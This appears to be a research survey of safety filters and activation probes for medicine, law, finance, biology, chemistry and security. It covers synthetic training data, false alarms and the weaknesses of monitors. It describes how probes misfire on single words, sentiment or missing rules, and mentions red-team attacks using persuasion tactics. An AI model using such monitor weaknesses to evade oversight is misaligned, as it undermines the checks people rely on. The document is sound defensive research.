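Filters for medicine, law, finance, biology and computer security face the same shortage of labelled examples as filters for low-resource languages. Real conversations in these fields are often confidential, and it can take an expert to judge whether an answer is harmful. Harmless and harmful conversations also share vocabulary. A nurse checking the maximum dose of insulin and a person planning a poisoning may ask nearly the same question, and a security analyst has to discuss the same malicious code as the attacker who wrote it.

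Developers mostly make up for the shortage by having language models write the training examples. Filters trained on these examples are good at telling harmful text from ordinary chats, but often much worse at telling it from harmless text in the same field.

### Training examples written from rules

Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (January 2025) on conversations that language models generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Experts can check such a list far faster than they could label thousands of conversations.

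He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, adapted this method to train streaming probes that detect requests for help with chemical weapons:

1. A language model splits the constitution for chemistry into single rules.
2. It invents experts and amateurs with different ways of speaking.
3. The software combines each rule with one of these characters and a persuasion tactic, such as role-play or an appeal to authority.
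4. For every combination, a language model writes a harmful request and a harmless scientific question on a related topic.

If there were 50 rules, 20 characters and 10 tactics, they would give 10,000 combinations and 20,000 examples. The last step also produces harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones, which Wang and colleagues' probes lacked.

He and colleagues tested their probes on 895 attacks by Anthropic's testers, mixed with several kinds of harmless text. They used a version of AUROC that averages the share of attacks caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. A perfect probe scores 100% and guessing scores about 2%. The table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B for probes trained with Cunningham and colleagues' method and with a new one.

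| Harmless text | Earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| School and college exam questions (MMLU) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Chemistry texts (ChemPile) | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Users' chats on other subjects | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| Users' chemistry questions | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The attacks are the same in every row, so the differences come from the harmless text. Exam questions are probably easy because they look so unlike a request to a chatbot. Real users' chemistry questions are the hardest in this table. The problem isn't visible in ordinary AUROC, where the new probe averages 98.7% in the chemistry tests.

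The gap is larger in biology. The new probe scored 96.0% when the harmless text was ordinary chat, but 68.3% on a private collection in which the harmless conversations are also about biology. A version of the windowed probe that Kramár and colleagues designed for Gemini fell from 93.4% to 19.6%. The two tests also use different harmful conversations, so the change in harmless text may not account for the whole drop.

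The new training method is meant to keep a single alarming word from triggering a flag. The probe still averages its logits over windows of 16 tokens, but training scores the whole conversation by the average of the eight highest windows. A single token can still raise all eight, because neighbouring windows overlap. If one token has a logit of 32 and the tokens around it have 0, all 16 windows containing that token average 2, so the eight highest windows also average 2.

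A second change targets such spikes more directly by penalising uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless conversations. On the chemistry tests, using eight windows raised the average score by 1 to 2 points on three models, and the penalty added less than 1 point. On Llama, these gains were no larger than the variation between training runs.

Changing which part of the model the probe reads helped more. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. The layer adds both outputs to a running list of numbers, which most probes read. Reading the MLP outputs instead raised the chemistry score by 7 to 12 points. In biology, the attention outputs worked best on two of the three models.

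### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues (June 2025) also trained their probes on invented conversations, about 8,000 in total, on subjects including medicine, law, finance and cybersecurity. The probes are meant to detect high-stakes situations, where a model's answer could have serious consequences. A patient's question about chest pain is high-stakes, but both the question and a good answer are harmless. The probes can select conversations for a closer check, but a filter that blocked everything they flagged would block many harmless medical conversations.

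GPT-4o first wrote pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages that people might send in them. Its early attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers removed the messages containing the most obvious of these words. A classifier that only counted words still sorted 88.9% of the remaining training messages correctly.

The best probes on Llama 3.3 70B averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six other text datasets. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model given the same task. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither method is good enough to use alone where false alarms affect users directly.

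The table lists results by test set. The agreement column shows how often human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels. The scores come from He and colleagues, who trained the same kind of probe on the same data for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and measured its performance with their version of AUROC.

| Test set | Contents | Agreement with labels | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 84% | 98.2% |
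| MT Samples | doctors' reports | 93% | 90.3% |
| Mental Health | social media posts | 92% | 77.8% |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | harmful requests to a chatbot | 89% | 75.1% |
| ToolACE | invented conversations with software tools | 87% | 49.0% |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 75% | 27.9% |

The probe did best on the two sets of clinical text, though one of them, MTS Dialog, has only 86 examples. It did worst on Aya Redteaming, where the reviewers and GPT-4o also agreed least. The Mental Health and ToolACE scores are less certain because He and colleagues list the sizes of these two sets the other way round from McKenzie and colleagues, and may have swapped the results too. In the original study, the probes did worse on Mental Health than nearly all the language models they were compared with, and the researchers could not explain why.

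Four of the test sets had spare real examples for training. Adding 32 of them, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, improved the probes, and adding more made the probes outperform the best language model. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both these and the invented conversations did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

Single words could still mislead the probe. It classified a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Calling a wound "minor" could lower the score even when the situation was serious.

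### Labelling the subject of each token

A filter could use a different threshold for each field if it could identify which field a response was about. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built TopicScope, a monitor that assigns each token to one of seven business topics, including law, finance and healthcare, but doesn't detect harm.

A language model processes text in two ways. In prefill, it reads existing text in a single pass, and in decode, it writes new text. It computes a token's activations the same way in both, so a developer can train a monitor on existing conversations and run it unchanged while the model writes.

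GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 10,000 conversations for the project, 7,000 of them for training. The monitor uses features from public sparse autoencoders for the last ten layers of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the most practical version, it keeps 150 of the 16,384 features in each layer, choosing those whose average activity differs most between topics relative to their variation within a topic. NExT-Guard ranks its features in much the same way. A small neural network in the monitor then predicts the topic from the selected features.

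On new conversations by GPT-5.6 Luna, this version had an average F1 of 0.95 to 0.96 with the larger Gemma model. When Gemma wrote its own answers, the monitor assigned 90% to 96% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about. Nobody had labelled the tokens in these answers, so a monitor that just repeated the topics in the prompt would also have scored well. The monitor probably wasn't doing this, because when the researchers cut one requested topic out of the prepared answers, it assigned only 1% to 4% of the tokens to that topic.

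The choice of features affected the model's own answers more than the prepared ones, so a test on existing text alone would have understated its effect. Mallagundla and Patel also tried keeping the most active features, whether or not they differed between topics. For one of the three networks, F1 on the prepared conversations dropped from 0.96 to 0.87, and the share of requested topics in the model's own answers dropped from 95% to 69%.

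Networks trained on the raw activations were about as accurate as those using the sparse autoencoder, but on the larger Gemma model they needed 7.6 to 20.7 million parameters instead of 1.4 to 3.6 million. The study didn't try fewer than 7,000 training conversations, so it doesn't show whether this method would work in a field where examples are scarce. The monitor also has no label for other subjects, so it labelled most inserted jokes and small talk "general news".

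### Rules built from reusable concepts

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, avoid collecting data for each kind of misuse. They train detectors for 23 general concepts, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax, and combine them into rules. Three of their rules are:

- **Tax scam:** threatening AND taxation
- **SQL injection** (an attack that smuggles commands into a database): writing a database query AND incorrect query syntax
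- **Phishing:** creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking them to provide something OR personal information)

An answer about the penalty for filing late involves tax but no threat, so it shouldn't trigger the tax rule. A developer can add a rule without retraining anything if the concepts it needs already exist. When a rule triggers, the developer can see which concepts triggered it and at which tokens.

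Each concept needs about 300 short example sentences, and GPT-4.1 wrote all 6,900 sentences used across the concepts. The chatbot's model receives each sentence with an instruction to think about the concept while revising it. A small neural network then learns to recognise the concept from the model's activations as it writes the revised text. The network needs no harmless training examples.

GAVEL averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.96 across nine kinds of misuse on Mistral 7B. It caught 95% of the phishing conversations, about 88% of the SQL injection conversations and 86% of the tax scams. It flagged at most 2% of harmless conversations on related subjects. An ordinary classifier trained on activations from each kind of misuse averaged 0.92 and flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing. In tests on four of these kinds of misuse, GAVEL worked about as well in Spanish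 and Mandarin as in English, although the concept sentences were in English.

GAVEL's false alarm rate was higher on ordinary conversations. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat and 0.8% of those from DialogSum, both public collections. GPT-4.1 wrote the concept sentences, the misuse conversations and the related harmless ones, so the main test may have been easier than real use.

The rules are another possible cause. In most of the experiments, a rule counts a concept as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation. A user who asks for tax advice and later wants a threatening line for a crime novel could therefore trigger the tax rule. The election rule is broader still, because it combines creating content with electoral politics and so, taken literally, forbids writing a neutral guide for voters.

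In one test, a chatbot promoted itself while giving medical advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations by looking for healthcare and trust-building together, while GPT-4 caught 24% by reading the text. A good doctor's reassuring answer also combines the two, so the 73% is only useful if GAVEL rarely flags ordinary medical advice.

### Applying a rule to a case

In regulated fields, harm often depends on a specific rule. Suppose a company must delete customer records within 90 days but has kept some for 400. A filter may flag this because it compared the two numbers, or because keeping personal data for a long time sounds bad. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) tested which explanation is right.

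One probe scores a text by its position along the direction between the average violating case and the average compliant case. On cases from 20 areas of regulation, including data protection, health privacy and finance, its average AUROC was 0.952 when it received the rule and the case together. The average was 0.955 when it received the case alone or with a rule from an unrelated area, and 0.563 when it received the rule alone.

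A direction that separates positive from negative film reviews scored 0.914 on the same cases as the probe, because descriptions of violations tend to sound negative. A filter could therefore score well without using the rule, so this test can't show whether a filter can use the rule.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a second test in which neither the rule nor the case gives away the answer. It has 200 sets of two rules and two cases. The deletion example would look like this:

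| | Company kept the records for 400 days | Company kept the records for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | violation | compliant |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | compliant | violation |

Each set pairs two rules with two cases. Each rule and each case appears once with each answer, so a filter has to consider both the rule and the case. Guessing gets all four combinations right in 6.25% of the sets.

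| Detector | AUROC | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on this test | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Language model, one-token answer | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, with written reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard use fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so their failure is unsurprising. Latent Policy Guard's results are more informative because it accepts custom rules. In a separate test, it identified the relevant rule correctly more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that rule with one that permitted the behaviour, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

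Written reasoning accounted for the language model's better results, though the researchers tested it on only 40 of the 200 sets. It is too slow to run at every token, but an operator could use it in a cascade, where a probe first chooses which responses to check. Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* cites the study as independent evidence for a pattern in its own results: probes often rank risky text correctly but can't determine whether a particular request is legitimate.

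A probe for weapons content can work well without comparing a rule with a case, because instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful under almost any policy. Difficulty with that comparison matters more for data protection or financial advice, where the same act can be legal in one place and illegal in another.

### Borrowing examples from other fields

If a field has no training examples, a developer can train a probe on other fields and hope it transfers. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with TRIDENT, a collection of questions based on the professional codes of financial analysts, American lawyers and American doctors. For each field, they trained a probe on ten other collections, including the other two TRIDENT fields, and tested it on the field they had left out. The table shows AUROC.

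| Field | Probe, other fields only | Word counts, other fields only | Probe trained on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| Finance | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Law | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.777 |

Among the three TRIDENT fields, the probe carried over fully to medicine, partly to finance and hardly at all to law. Word counts carried over better in all three, which suggests that violations in these fields share some typical wording. The medical result is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects breaches of medical ethics rather than typical wording.

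Thresholds carried over even less well than rankings. When Sadhu and colleagues used one threshold for all fields, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. On the regulatory cases, guard models instead missed most violations, catching only 8% to 22% at their default thresholds. Resetting those thresholds with ten labelled pairs raised F1 from 0.09–0.27 to 0.58–0.80. A small sample from the new field is therefore worth collecting even for a filter trained elsewhere, as Aziz and colleagues found for new languages.

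### False alarms on legitimate work

Schwarz's matched requests produced the highest false alarm rates at a fixed threshold. His main probe blocked most of the harmless requests in Twin-70 and 47% to 100% of those in his three other collections. Twin-70 has ten categories with seven harmless requests each, and on four of the five models, the probe blocked all seven in at least one category. Some of Google's probes for Gemini also flagged many harmless security conversations.

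These figures don't predict how often a filter would interrupt a working chemist or security analyst, because Schwarz's requests are deliberately close to harmful ones. He and his colleagues report that their streaming probes still do worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, especially long ones. Several pages of legitimate technical discussion can produce steadily high scores, so averaging over more tokens doesn't remove the error.

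The coverage of the studies cited here is also uneven:

| Field | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | weapons attacks against harmless scientific text | false alarms among working scientists |
| Computer security | requests for cyberattacks, phishing, SQL injection | false alarms in defenders' daily work |
| Medicine | high-stakes conversations, professional ethics, hidden advertising | dangerous medical advice as a model writes it |
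| Finance | professional ethics, regulatory cases, tax and shopping scams | harmful financial advice as a model writes it |
| Law | professional ethics, regulatory cases | harmful legal advice as a model writes it |

Better training data can't solve every case, because the text may not show who is asking. An authorised investigator and a thief can send identical requests to analyse a malicious program. Schwarz suggests that services also use verified information about a user's role and permissions, and send uncertain cases to a person.
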